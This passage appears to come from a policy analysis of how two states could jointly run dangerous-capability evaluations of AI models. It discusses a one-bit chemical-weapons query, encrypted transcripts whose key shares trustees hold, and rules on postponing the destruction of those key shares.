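They can settle it at the review on 1 August, and the new label takes effect with version 3 on 1 September. Neither state knows yet which future models will be rated "high" in chemistry, so neither has much leverage to demand concessions from the other.

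The March transcript is a harder case. At the same review, State B asks to add the one-bit question about chemical weapons, with the answer going to both governments. If State A expects a "no" based on its own tests, it has good reason to agree, because a "no" would restore some of the reassurance lost when the March labels lapsed.

If State A expects a "yes", it may stall until 6 October, when the trustees will destroy their shares of the key. The policy should postpone the destruction while a request is pending. By the earlier estimate, each extra month of storage adds a theft risk of about 0.5 units, which is small compared with the value of the answer. But State B could preserve the evidence indefinitely by filing one request after another, so each run should allow only one postponement, of perhaps 60 days.

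If State A still refuses, State B can only ask to test the same weights under version 3. It can't open the transcript alone, and it has no finding to disclose under the emergency clause, because nobody has read the answers. For later runs, the two governments can add to version 3's list the broader question about any workable way to kill many people. The panel could then ask about the next danger missing from the list without a new amendment, as long as someone thought to look for it.
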